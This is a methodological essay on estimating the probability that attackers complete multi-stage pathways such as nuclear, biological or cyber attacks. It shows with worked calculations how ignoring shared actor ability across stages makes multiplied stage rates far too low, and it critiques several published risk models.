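Suppose that half of all groups have a 90% chance of passing each barrier and the other half have a 10% chance. The marginal rate is 50% at every barrier, as in Mueller's first calculation. But 0.9 to the twentieth power is 12%, so about 6% of all groups pass all twenty barriers. That is roughly 64,000 times the figure from multiplying the marginal rates (own calculation), far more than Mueller's thousandfold allowance covers.

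The conditional success rate is 50% at the first barrier, 82% at the second, 89% at the third and about 90% from then on. An estimate of 50% is therefore right at the first barrier and far too low at the other nineteen. The 6% is close to Bunn's 5.6% only by coincidence.

The table shows the factor by which the naive product is too low when the two kinds of group have more similar success rates or the chain is shorter. The marginal rate is 50% throughout (own calculation).

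| Chances of the two halves | 3 barriers | 10 barriers | 20 barriers | True chance of passing all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 40% and 60% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 19 | 1 in 55,000 |
| 30% and 70% | 1.5 | 14 | 420 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 20% and 80% | 2.1 | 55 | 6,000 | 1 in 170 |
| 10% and 90% | 2.9 | 180 | 64,000 | 1 in 16 |

Strong groups can greatly raise the overall chance of success even if they are rare. Suppose that one group in a hundred has a 90% chance of passing each barrier and the rest have a 49.6% chance, which keeps the average at 50%. The chance that a randomly chosen group passes all twenty is then about one in 820, more than a thousand times the naive figure, and nearly all of it comes from the one strong group in a hundred (own calculation). In a chain this long, the overall chance of success depends mainly on how good the best groups are, which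 a survey of how hard each barrier is for a typical group would barely reflect.

None of this is evidence about real groups, because the 90% is invented and far above anything Mueller considers realistic. Mueller thinks even odds are too generous at almost every barrier. If the best group in the world has an even chance at each barrier, the calculation gives at most one in a million. In the example, a single ability also decides the outcome at all twenty barriers. If four unrelated abilities governed five barriers each, with the same chances of 90% and 10%, the share of groups passing all twenty would fall from 6% to 0.8% (own calculation). That is still about 8,000 times the naive figure, but trade-offs like the one between loyalty and skill would lower it further.

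Dependence also matters when there are several attempts. If a pathway has twenty stages, each with an independent 50% chance of success, twelve attempts have about one chance in 87,000 of producing a success. If instead half of the groups have a 90% chance at each stage and half have a 10% chance, the chance of a success is 53% when twelve different groups, picked at random, try once each. It is 39% when one randomly picked group tries twelve times, because half the time that group is a weak one and its extra attempts add almost nothing (own calculation).

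The table also helps in judging the claim that errors in the stage rates matter more than dependence. Changing every rate from one in two to one in three moves the answer by a factor of 3,300, which is more than dependence does in the 30% and 70% row and less than it does in the 20% and 80% row. But an effect this large requires the analyst to be wrong in the same direction at every barrier. If each of the twenty rates were too high or too low at random by a factor of 1.5, many of the errors would cancel, and the product would typically be off by a factor of about six (own calculation). The errors from ignoring shared ability don't cancel, because each one makes the product too low. An analyst who is confident that the mistakes in the stage rates are unrelated therefore has more reason to worry about dependence.

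### When the shortcut is tolerable

When a chain has few stages and each is fairly likely to succeed, the naive product can't be far below the true rate. With three stages at 50%, the product is 12.5%. The true rate can't exceed 50%, so the product is at most four times too low, whatever the actors are like. The product can be much further off if each stage is very hard, even when there are few stages. Three stages at 1% give a product of one in a million, but the true rate could be as high as one in a hundred (own calculation).

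Multiplying the marginal rates also produces less error when the actors are similar. If the analyst has already narrowed the population to groups with much the same skill and money, the marginal and conditional rates will be close. In the 40% and 60% row of the table, the product over ten barriers is too low by a factor of about three, which is small compared with most disagreements about nuclear terrorism. With twenty barriers the factor is 19, so the actors have to be more alike in longer chains to keep the error small.

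The product can also serve as a rough lower bound, provided that whatever helps at one stage doesn't hurt at another and that the stage rates are accurate averages or underestimates. If the product is high enough to justify a precaution, correcting for dependence will only strengthen the case. A low product can't justify skipping the precaution, because the true figure may be thousands of times higher.

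Mueller's calculation is meant to show that a risk is very small, which a lower bound on that risk can't do. One in a million isn't reliably a lower bound either, because the 50% odds are deliberately generous. They raise the product, while ignoring shared ability lowers it, and the calculation doesn't show which effect is larger.

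## The case for estimating each stage given success at the earlier ones

An analyst can multiply stage probabilities without assuming the stages are independent by estimating each stage only for the actors who would reach it. The product is then exact by the chain rule. The difficulty is getting estimates for each stage that are conditional on success at the earlier ones.

The analyst first chooses a population, such as all groups that make a serious attempt in a given year, and estimates what share of them would pass stage one. The analyst then pictures the groups that passed, which are probably more skilled and better funded than those that failed, and estimates stage two for them alone. The analyst estimates each later stage the same way, picturing only the groups that have passed every earlier stage.

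Each conditional rate must be consistent with the marginal rates. Suppose that half of all actors pass stage one and 20% of all actors would pass stage two. The conditional rate at stage two can then be at most 40%, which it reaches if every actor who would pass stage two also passes stage one. This check is useful only when the earlier stage is fairly easy. If just 1% of actors pass stage one, their success rate at stage two could be anything from 0 to 100%, because such a small group hardly affects the overall 20% (own calculation).

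A conditional rate covers everything that links one stage to the next. Selection and learning raise it, while a depleted budget or alerted police lower it. An expert can combine these effects in one number without deciding how many separate abilities the actors have. But the number holds only for one population and one set of earlier stages. If stage one becomes easier, the analyst has to revisit every later rate.

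### Righetti's six factors

The clearest worked example is Righetti's model of epidemics caused by lone attackers, which multiplies six factors. Righetti estimates most of them separately for biologists with laboratory doctorates, for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and for everyone else. The table gives the baseline values for the bachelor's degree group, before any new help from AI.

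| Factor | Meaning | Science graduates |
|---|---|---|
| A | Number of people with this education and enough money | 20 million |
| L | Share who could do the laboratory work under good conditions | 1% |
| O | Share of those who would also succeed in real-world conditions | 26% to 50% |
| R | Share who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million |
| E | Chance that an attack starts an epidemic killing at least 10,000 people | 20% |
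| D | Average deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million |

The first three factors give the number of people capable of an attack, and the fourth, R, accounts for intent. In a real plot intent comes first, but the chain rule allows any order, provided that R is the rate of intent among capable people.

O is the operational success rate. Several experts and forecasters who reviewed an earlier draft pointed out that laboratory and operational success could be strongly correlated. People may succeed at the difficult laboratory work because they are unusually capable or put in unusual effort, and either would help them with the rest. Righetti agreed that the model should use the operational success rate of people who have succeeded in the laboratory, and that this is probably higher than the rate for people in general. According to a footnote, conditioning on laboratory success will make little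 or no difference if that success is mostly luck.

Most of Righetti's evidence on operational success, from past plots and a survey, describes people in general. It suggested a rate of about 20% for novices, with a range of 10% to 60%. Righetti raised this to 50% by judgement because the model applies the rate only to novices who have succeeded in the laboratory.

### Three figures for one rate

The 50% appears in the text but in none of the tables. The table directly below that passage gives 26% for both groups of novices, with a range of 10% to 70%. The table in the executive summary gives 33% and labels the row as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". The figures make sense only as success rates, because if the label were right, authorities would stop 67% of the trained biologists and only 33% of the novices, whereas biologists should do better according to the text. Righetti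 writes in the appendix on operational success that the estimate is already conditional on laboratory success, but doesn't give a final number there.

The published head counts imply another figure, 40%. In the table with the 26%, 250,000 science graduates would succeed in the laboratory and 100,000 of them would also succeed operationally. Probably, the 26% is a midpoint and the counts use an average. On a logarithmic scale, 26% is halfway between 10% and 70%. Righetti fits beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 100%, to probabilities like this one. A beta distribution with 90% of its weight between 10% and 70% has a mean of about 37% (own calculation). This would explain the 26% and roughly the 40%, but not the 50%.

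The choice of rate for novices matters little in the baseline, because trained biologists account for about three-quarters of the risk and their rate is 65% or 67% in every table. With Righetti's other point estimates, changing the novices' rate from 26% to 50% raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.20%. In Righetti's scenario with strong AI assistance, novices account for most of the risk, and the same change raises the chance from 1.1% to 2.0% (own calculation). Righetti's published results, 0.15% and 1.05%, are close to what 26% gives, so they seem to include a much smaller correction for selection than the text describes.

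The operational success rate could rise from 20% to 50%, given laboratory success, if a small group of science graduates were much better than the rest at both stages. Suppose one graduate in twenty has a 12% chance of laboratory success and a 70% chance of operational success, and the rest have chances of 0.4% and 17%. The averages are then about 1% and 20%, and half of those who succeed in the laboratory would also succeed operationally (own calculation). The best twentieth would have to be about thirty times as likely as the others to succeed in the laboratory, and four times as likely to succeed operationally. Differences that large in the laboratory aren't far-fetched, since the forecasts Righetti collected put most of the novices' laboratory successes among the few who would persist for a year. The operational difference is harder to defend. One reviewer warned that someone who can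 handle the science may be terrible at operational security, and in that case the rate should stay near 20%.

Righetti decided against a formal correlation parameter to keep the model transparent and easy to amend. Readers can enter their own operational rate in an online version, but they can't change how strongly that rate depends on laboratory success. If they raise the laboratory rate, the operational rate stays the same, even though the group passing the first stage would be less selected.

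Righetti applies the conditional method in full only to the operational rate. Intent also varies between groups in the model, and biologists get a rate ten times that of science graduates, partly because people who expect to succeed may be more willing to try. Within a group, however, everyone gets the same rate, whether or not they are capable. Reviewers disagreed even on the direction of the link between training and intent. Four thought that people with technical training were less likely to radicalise, and two thought they were more likely. Righetti also uses a 20% chance of an epidemic, given an attack, for all three groups, but the median expert and the median forecaster expected that chance to differ between them.

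### Conditional in name only

Anterola and colleagues call the stage rates in their cyber model conditional, although they also neglect correlation between stages. Whether the rates are conditional depends on where they came from.

Anterola and colleagues take their numbers for mid-level criminals from another team's study of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, but apply them to a different attack, the takeover of an organisation's whole network. They warn that the two attacks have different bottlenecks, and that plausible changes to two stages would move the product from its central value of 8.4% to between 5% and 12%.

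Even if the original figures were correctly conditional, they described criminals who had passed the early stages of a ransomware attack. The people who get through the early stages of a network takeover may be a different, more able group, with a different success rate at the later stages. A conditional rate can safely be reused for another pathway only if the earlier stages select people in much the same way. This problem has limited effect here because the paper's estimates of total harm don't use the product. For these attackers, the estimates rely on tests in which AI systems attempted a complete simulated attack.

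In their six-stage biological model, Anterola and colleagues also condition the rates on the actor's tier, but experts have to supply the numbers because there are no past attacks to measure. They suggest asking these experts how likely a hypothetical novice would be to succeed at the fourth stage "if they attempted it".

That is a question about a marginal rate. Most novices would never reach the fourth stage, and the few who did would be unlike the rest. An expert who answers the question as worded will describe a typical novice, and the answer will still describe a typical novice if the analyst puts it into a formula for conditional rates. To get a conditional rate, the analyst would have to ask about novices who had already completed the first three stages.

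Sorting actors into tiers removes part of the error. Suppose half of all actors are novices and half are experts. Half the novices have a 5% chance of success at every stage and half have 15%, while half the experts have 20% and half have 40%. The table compares three ways of estimating the chance that a randomly chosen actor completes six stages (own calculation).

| Method | Chance of completing six stages |
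|---|---|
| Multiply the marginal rates of the whole population | 0.006% |
| Multiply the marginal rates within each tier, then average the tiers | 0.036% |
| True rate | 0.104% |

Using tiers brings the estimate from about 16 times too low to about 3 times too low. The remaining error comes from differences between members of the same tier, which are lost when the question is about a typical member. If everyone in a tier had the same chances, its marginal and conditional rates would be equal and the wording of the question wouldn't matter.

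### A rule from nuclear safety

Nuclear safety analysts have long used a rule for turning ordinary probabilities into conditional ones. In human-reliability analysis, they estimate how often people make mistakes in running a plant, and a serious accident may require several mistakes in a row. If one operator misreads an instruction, a colleague with the same training may well misread it too. In 1983 Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), in which the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence between two tasks. A formula then converts the second task's ordinary probability into a probability given the outcome of the first. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes a handbook on the method that also covers estimating conditional probabilities directly.

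Nuclear analysts use the formulas mainly for repeated failure, but the formulas have the same form for repeated success. The table shows the results for marginal success rates of 20% and 1% (own calculation).

| Dependence | Conditional rate | If p is 20% | If p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 20% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 24% | 6% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 31% | 15% |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 60% | 50.5% |
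| Complete | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Each formula moves p a fixed fraction of the way to 100%, which is 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. If both stages have the same marginal rate, this fraction is also the correlation between success at the two stages (own calculation). A correlation of 0.05 therefore counts as low dependence, although correlations of about that size can make the naive product several times too low over five stages.

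On this scale, Righetti's three figures for novices imply three different levels of dependence. Raising 20% to 26% corresponds to slightly more than low dependence, raising it to 33% to slightly more than moderate, and raising it to 50% to a level between moderate and high. Requiring the analyst to choose a level and write it down would have made the inconsistency easier to spot.

THERP has worse faults than conditioning only on the task immediately before. Suppose that half of all actors have a 5% chance of success at each of five stages and half have a 35% chance. The marginal rate is 20%, and the conditional rate at stage two is 31%, which matches THERP's moderate dependence level. Applying the moderate formula at all four later stages gives an end-to-end rate of 0.20%. The true rate is 0.26%, and multiplying the marginal rates gives 0.03% (own calculation). An analyst who chose the right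 dependence level would therefore get an estimate about three-quarters of the true rate.

The THERP formulas are much less suitable for very hard stages. Even low dependence, the lowest level above zero, raises a marginal rate of 0.1% to a conditional rate of 5.1%. Some results are impossible. If half of all actors pass stage one and 0.1% of all actors would pass stage two, the conditional rate at stage two can't exceed 0.2%, but the low-dependence formula still gives 5.1% (own calculation). An analyst who uses THERP for an attack pathway should check each result against the marginal rates.

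The fractions are also open to question, since Swain and Guttmann assigned them. In *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, Yang and Park set out to revise the equations. Better fractions for plant operators might still be wrong for attackers. Operators have passed the same training and hiring checks, so they probably differ from one another less than would-be attackers do.

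In a newer NRC method, the analyst looks for the causes of dependence, works out how one failure changes the circumstances of later tasks, and recalculates the later probabilities for those circumstances. For an attack pathway, this would suit detection or a depleted budget, because events at stage one change what an actor faces at stage two. It would miss actor selection, which doesn't change any individual actor's circumstances, so the analyst would leave the marginal rate unchanged.

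Some nuclear analysts also use a cruder safeguard. They set a minimum for the joint probability of several human errors and use it whenever the calculated figure is lower, because they distrust the tiny numbers that come from multiplying many error rates. An analyst of attack pathways could set a similar minimum for the probability of success at every stage combined. This would prevent results like one in 3.5 billion, but the analyst would have to justify the minimum, and for a long pathway it could determine the answer.

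### Whether experts adjust enough

The main objection to the conditional method is that people adjust too little. They may agree that anyone who reaches stage five must be exceptional, yet still give an estimate that fits an ordinary actor. Righetti warned reviewers about this "multiple-stage fallacy", the tendency of estimates with many steps to come out too low. This happens, according to Righetti, because people don't fully take the earlier successes as given and hesitate to assign probabilities as extreme as the situation calls for. Righetti's example was the step from laboratory to operational success.

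Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records did the exercise. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it. At least one found the instruction impossible to follow, writing "I don't know how to 'condition' the operational success on the laboratory success" because the two were too intertwined. For people without a science degree, the median expert put the operational rate between 5.5% and 40%, compared with Righetti's 10% to 70%. The geometric mean of the experts' range is about 15% (own calculation), which is lower than the 20% Righetti gave novices before any adjustment. The experts may have thought this group less able than Righetti did, or they may have adjusted very little. The survey collected only the final figure, so there is no way to tell.

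Righetti also asked the reviewers for an overall estimate after showing them what their own inputs implied, so anyone who thought the multiplication had produced too low a number could give a higher one. Several reviewers departed from the calculated result, but the two sets of answers were similar overall. This is weak evidence that the reviewers had conditioned properly, because they had just seen the calculated figure and had already read Righetti's estimates. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that they had adjusted enough, because nobody knows the true rates.

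The best reply to the objection is that a partial adjustment is better than none. In the earlier example of 100 strong and 900 weak actors, the true end-to-end rate over three stages is 1.26%, and the naive product is about 15 times too low. An expert who moved only halfway from the marginal rate to the true conditional rate at each stage would get 0.51%, 2.5 times too low (own calculation).

The reply is weaker for long pathways, where small shortfalls in the adjustments compound. In the earlier example of twenty barriers, half of all groups had a 90% chance at each barrier and half had 10%, so the true rate was about 6%. If experts made only half the needed adjustment at each barrier, the estimate would be 0.05%, which is far better than the naive one in a million but still about 110 times too low (own calculation). An analyst can reduce the problem by combining barriers into a few broad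 stages, so that experts have fewer adjustments to get wrong.

Experts can also adjust too much. If the right operational rate for Righetti's novices were 26%, using 50% would nearly double the estimated number who could carry out an attack. Asking each expert for both the marginal and the conditional rate would at least show how much they adjusted. A critic could then accept an expert's view of how hard the stage is for people in general and dispute only how much better people who completed the earlier stages would do.

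## The case for modelling the actor's ability explicitly

Experts who condition on earlier success have to imagine at each stage how capable the remaining actors are. An analyst can instead describe the actors' ability once and calculate which actors remain after each stage. If the description is good enough, this calculation will produce most of the dependence between stages without anyone having to guess it.

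### Groups of actors

The simplest way to model ability is to calculate separately for each group, as Righetti does for trained biologists, science graduates and everyone else. The calculation here uses laboratory success rates of 20%, 1% and 0.1% for the three groups, operational rates of 65%, 26% and 26%, and yearly rates of intent of 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million. The groups' combined yearly chance of causing an epidemic is 0.16%, the same as before. Averaging each rate over all 220 million people before multiplying would give 0.027%, about six times too low (own calculation).

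Trained biologists make up 0.07% of these people, but 7% of those who could do the laboratory work, 16% of those who would also succeed operationally and 74% of those who would also attempt an attack. If all three groups had the same rate of intent, averaging each stage's probability across the groups before multiplying would give an estimate only 9% too low (own calculation). Most of the effect of modelling the groups separately therefore comes from the assumption that trained people are more likely to attempt an attack. Righetti's reviewers were split on that assumption.

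The groups do little about the link between laboratory and operational success, because the operational rates differ by a factor of only 2.5 and nearly everyone has the lower one. A different way of grouping people might do more. Righetti chose education because the literature on expertise and the available data both use it, and mentions wealth and "agenticness", roughly how much initiative a person takes, as alternatives. The choice matters because of how covariance splits up:

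covariance in the population = covariance between group averages + average covariance within groups

Multiplying stage success rates within each group accounts for differences between groups but not for differences among people in the same group, so it misses any advantage that a persistent science graduate has over one who gives up after a week.

### Persistence

Righetti does account for differences within the groups when estimating laboratory success, by considering how long would-be attackers would keep trying. Of those willing to try for at least one month, Righetti estimates that about 32% would continue to three months, 16% to six, 8% to twelve and 4% to twenty-four. Half of the remaining actors would drop out each time the duration doubles.

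The evidence for this curve is indirect. Righetti based it on planning times in past attacks, few of which were biological, and on a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. Data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions served as a sanity check.

Survey respondents also estimated how likely people were to succeed in the laboratory after a given amount of effort. For science graduates, the median estimate was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. The table combines these estimates with the curve, treating the chance of success in under three months as negligible (own calculation).

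| Time before giving up | Share of actors | Laboratory success rate | Successes per 10,000 actors | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | about 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 13 | 13% |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 28 | 29% |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 56 | 58% |

The total is 97 successes per 10,000 actors, which is close to Righetti's 1%. In Righetti's calculation, 63% of the predicted successes come from people who invest at least twelve months, and 85% from those who invest at least six. The table's shares differ slightly, probably because its bands are coarser. In both, about one actor in twelve accounts for most of the successes.

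Righetti describes persistence as helping at both the laboratory and the operational stage, but in the model it affects only the laboratory rate. Righetti adjusted the operational rate by judgement, but could have derived the adjustment from the curve. Suppose the operational success rate is 15% for graduates who give up within six months, 35% for those who last six to twelve months and 55% for those who last longer. These rates are invented, but they average 20%, which is Righetti's unadjusted figure for novices. Among graduates who succeed in the laboratory, the average is 44% (own calculation). Differences in persistence could therefore more than double the rate without any difference in talent.

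The curve is the same for all three education groups. Righetti justifies this by citing the survey, in which the experts expected only small differences. But Righetti adds that trained biologists might try for longer because they expect to succeed. If so, ability and persistence are correlated, and the actors who succeed are even less typical than the table implies.

A more basic problem is that persistence isn't fixed in advance. People are more likely to carry on when the work is going well, so those who last a year include many who were succeeding anyway. An expert who says that 7% succeed after twelve months might mean that a year's work would give an ordinary graduate a 7% chance, or that the graduates who last a year are good enough to have a 7% chance. The calculation is the same for both, but paying ordinary graduates to continue for a year would bring their success rate to 7% only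 in the first case.

### A continuous scale of ability

Groups and bands of persistence are approximations to a continuous scale. The standard model for such a scale comes from statistics and psychological testing, and here it takes the name normal-threshold model. Each actor has an ability Z, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At stage j the actor also has luck e, drawn afresh from the same kind of curve. The actor's score at the stage is

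score at stage j = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e

The actor passes a stage if the score is above its threshold, which the analyst sets to match the marginal success rate. For a rate of 20% the threshold is 0.84, because a fifth of a standard normal curve lies above that point. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between an actor's scores at two stages, and also the share of the variance in scores that ability explains. The stages are independent at ρ = 0, where the scores depend only on luck. At ρ = 1 they depend only on ability, so if every stage has a 20% success rate, the same fifth of actors pass all of them.

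An actor of ability z passes a stage with probability

p(z) = Φ((√ρ × z − threshold) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The end-to-end rate for three equally hard stages is the average of p(z)³ over the population. The table shows the result when the marginal rate is 20% at each stage (own calculation).

| Latent correlation | Success rate at stage two, given stage one | Success rate at stage three, given both | End-to-end rate |
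|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 31% | 39% | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 57% | 5.0% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 74% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 20% |

With a latent correlation of 0.5, about 5% of actors complete the pathway, six times the 0.8% expected if the stages were independent. The correlation between passing one stage and passing another is lower than the latent correlation, at 0.29 in this case. A researcher who measured 0.29 from pass-or-fail results and used it as the latent correlation ρ would underestimate the end-to-end rate.

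A single value of ρ determines every conditional rate in the pathway, however many stages it has. It also puts different experts' adjustments on a common scale. If 1% of science graduates pass the laboratory stage and 20% of all graduates would pass the operational one, then Righetti's three published operational rates of 26%, 33% and 50% correspond to latent correlations of about 0.07, 0.15 and 0.32 (own calculation). None of these correlations is large, but the 1% who pass the laboratory stage are so heavily selected that even a weak correlation substantially raises their success rate at the operational stage.

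The best argument for modelling ability explicitly is that a list of conditional rates can become wrong when a stage changes. Suppose a new tool lets everyone pass stage one. An analyst using the list might set stage one to 100%, leave the other two stages at 44% and 57%, and get an end-to-end rate of 25%. The normal-threshold model accounts for the fact that stage one no longer filters out weaker actors, and gives 8.7% (own calculation). The list gave the right end-to-end rate before the change, but the analyst's new estimate is almost three times too high.

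Some stages may depend on ability more than others. The analyst can account for this by giving each stage its own ρ, low where luck dominates and high where skill does, or by adding a second ability that matters at only some stages. Either change adds numbers that the analyst has to justify.

The normal-threshold model uses a copula, a function that takes the marginal rates and returns the probability of passing every stage. Copulas let an analyst choose the success rates separately from the dependence between stages. The model's bell curves imply the normal copula, under which the share of actors who pass one stage and also pass a second, equally hard one falls towards zero as the stages get harder. At a latent correlation of 0.5, that share is 44% for stages with a 20% success rate and 13% (own calculation) for stages with a 1% success rate. With some other copulas, such as the one based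 on Student's t distribution, the share doesn't fall to zero, so more of the actors who are outstanding at one stage are outstanding at the next.

### What a Bayesian network conditions on

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables linked by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend only on the variables with arrows leading into it. An analyst could put the actor's ability at the top, with an arrow to every stage. Murray and colleagues drew networks of this kind for their nine cyberattacks, but put the AI system's benchmark score at the top instead. The score is the hardest task that the AI can complete on one of two standard tests of hacking skill, and the chance of success at each step of the attack depends on it. They write that conditioning on benchmarks helps capture the dependence between steps.

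A more capable AI helps with several stages, so an analyst who is uncertain of its capability score should expect success rates at those stages to be high together or low together. This correlation is separate from any caused by some attackers being better than others. Suppose an AI might be weak, giving every attacker a 10% chance at each of three stages, or strong, giving every attacker 30%, and the analyst thinks both equally likely. The expected end-to-end success rate is 1.4%, the same as if the AI's capability were known and half of the attackers had a 10% chance at each stage and half had 30%.

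If the attackers are all alike and the uncertainty is about the AI, a test result removes the dependence between stages, and multiplying the stage rates that fit the result is then correct. If the attackers differ, no amount of testing the AI removes the dependence. With 50 independent attackers, the chance of at least one success is 40% when the uncertainty is about the AI and 51% when the attackers are a mixture (own calculation).

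For their main results, Murray and colleagues set the score to a known level, either the best AI systems had reached by late 2025 or full marks on the benchmarks. A fixed score can't create any dependence. They suggest that a spread of scores could also represent attackers using several AI models of different quality. That would be a real difference between attackers, though only in their tools.

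The method rates attackers' skill on a five-level scale, from amateur hackers to the most capable states. Each scenario has one level, so the nine scenarios work like actor groups, and the method ignores differences in skill within a level. Each simulation run takes all its numbers from a single expert, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together. The resulting correlation reflects disagreement among experts rather than differences in attackers' ability.

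The network would need one more variable, t, for the attacker's ability. With B as the benchmark score and s1 to sn as success at each step, the chance of a successful attack would be

P(success) = sum over t of P(t) × P(s1 given t, B) × … × P(sn given t, B)

Modelling three levels of ability would triple the number of stage estimates each expert has to give. But analysts could then calculate the chance of success at one stage given success at another, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge their network can't provide.

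Ability would also have to affect how often attackers try. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a shorter account of the method, explains that the team split the frequency of attacks into the number of actors and the attempts per actor, to show whether AI brings in new attackers or leads existing ones to attack more often. If half the attackers have a 30% chance of success at each of three stages, the other half have a 10% chance, and the more able half make three times as many attempts, the average attempt succeeds 2.1% of the time, compared with 1.4% if both halves try equally often (own calculation).

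### Actors of very unequal power

All the examples so far have used modest differences between actors, but a state weapons programme and a lone amateur differ much more than that. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of N steps attempted by actors whose power follows a power law. In such a distribution, weak actors are very common and enormously strong ones are rare, but far less rare than under a bell curve. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, and the steps are independent for any given actor.

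They found that if an attack occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose there are 10,000 individuals with a 1% chance of success at every stage, 100 organised groups with a 20% chance and one state programme with a 90% chance. The table gives the expected number of successes if each actor tries once, and each kind of actor's share of them (own calculation with invented numbers).

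| Stages | Expected successes | Individuals | Groups | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 83% | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | 5.8 | 17% | 69% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1% | 52% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Each extra stage cuts the individuals' successes a hundredfold and the state programme's by a tenth. The average success rate at a single stage is 1.2%, and almost all of it comes from individuals and groups. An analyst who raised that average to the fifth power to estimate success over five stages would underestimate the number of successes by a factor of about 250,000, because the average barely reflects the state programme, which accounts for almost all five-stage successes.

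Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for one class of biological weapon a single step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than those before it, so only highly resourced actors could complete the chain. Montague supports the claim about difficulty with argument rather than measurement. Montague also reads Sandberg and Nelson as saying that weak actors make up most of the danger, which matches their result for short chains but not their main result.

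If Montague is right, the other steps matter little, because anyone capable of the hardest one could probably manage the rest. Suppose 0.1% of actors can pass the hardest step and 20% can pass each of four others. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about one in 600,000. If everyone who can pass the hardest step can also pass the others, the true rate is one in 1,000 (own calculation).

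The power-law model has influenced recent policy work. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judged that an AI model for designing proteins could plausibly make four of the seven steps in such a chain easier. They cite Sandberg and Nelson for the idea that easing steps effectively shortens the chain. But whether an easier step works like a missing one depends on how each actor's chance of passing it changes. A step stops selecting for more able actors if everyone now passes it, but it selects as strongly as before if every actor's chance has doubled. Qureshi and colleagues' verbal ratings, from "unlikely" to "likely", aren't detailed enough to distinguish these cases.

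### When the distribution is a guess

Nobody has measured how ability is distributed among potential attackers. Sandberg and Nelson assume a power law and the normal-threshold model uses a bell curve, so a critic can fairly object that the answer depends on the assumed distribution. Better data on stage success rates wouldn't necessarily show which distribution is right. In each of the three populations in the table, 20% of actors would pass any one stage and 8.7% would pass any two, so testing people on single stages and pairs of stages couldn't distinguish the populations (own calculation).

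| Population | 3 stages | 5 stages | 10 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% have a 44% chance at each stage, the rest have none | 3.8% | 0.7% | 0.01% |
| Ability follows a bell curve, latent correlation 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 7% always succeed, the rest have a 14% chance at each stage | 7.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

Over ten stages, the highest figure is about 600 times the lowest. Almost all of the difference comes from the upper tail, meaning how many actors would pass nearly every stage.

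The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means rerunning the model with a range of plausible distributions to see whether the conclusion changes. This works well for three stages. The figures in the table run from 3.8% to 7.1%, and if each actor's outcomes are independent and the stages are equally hard, no population with these one-stage and two-stage rates could fall outside that range. The naive product, which assumes independence between stages across the population, is 0.8%, so an analyst could reject it without knowing the distribution. The analyst could still reject it for ten stages, because even the lowest figure is about 1,000 times the naive product, but a range from 0.01% to 6.9% is too wide to serve as an estimate.

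Righetti's persistence curve has the same weakness, as its published ranges show. The estimated share of actors who last three months ranges from 20% to 60%, and the share who last two years ranges from 1% to 20%. At the low end of every range, the survey's success rates imply that 0.4% of science graduates would succeed in the laboratory, and a third of those successes would come from people who last at least a year. At the high end, 2.6% would succeed, and four-fifths of the successes would come from that group (own calculation).

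Sensitivity analysis also covers only the distributions the analyst thought to include. An analyst who tries ten bell curves of different widths will get a reassuringly narrow range and may still have missed the one state programme. But this objection applies to the other methods too. An expert who puts a conditional rate at 50% has made some assumption about the best actors, and an analyst who multiplies marginal rates has assumed that no actor is better than average. An explicit distribution at least lets critics see the assumption and change it.

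### Estimating ability from records

An analyst who has records of people moving through a series of stages can estimate the effect of measured traits instead of guessing. But few people reach the last stages. Zhu, Schappe and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Using Bayesian Sequential Logistic Regression to Model the Organ Transplant Selection Process*, which follows kidney and liver patients through referral, evaluation, committee review, the waiting list and transplant. The usual method fits a separate regression at each stage, using only the patients who reached it, so its results for the last stages are unreliable.

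Zhu and colleagues fitted all four steps together. They split the effect of each trait into an overall effect, shared by every step, and a deviation for each step that the model shrinks towards zero unless the data support it. Information from the early steps, which have more data, therefore makes the estimates for the later steps more stable. In simulations, the joint model gave smaller errors than separate regressions. In the patient data, it found late-stage associations that the separate regressions had missed, as well as factors that helped at one step and hurt at another.

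A similar model could use records of criminal groups or failed plots, with training and funding as the traits. It would pool information across stages, as attack data require, and the deviations would let a trait matter more at some stages than others. But the transplant model has no term for unmeasured differences between patients, and for attackers those differences may be the largest. Unmeasured skill would also distort the estimated effects of the measured traits. Groups that reach a late stage with little money will tend to be unusually skilled, so among the groups still active, money could appear to make no difference or even to reduce the chance of success.

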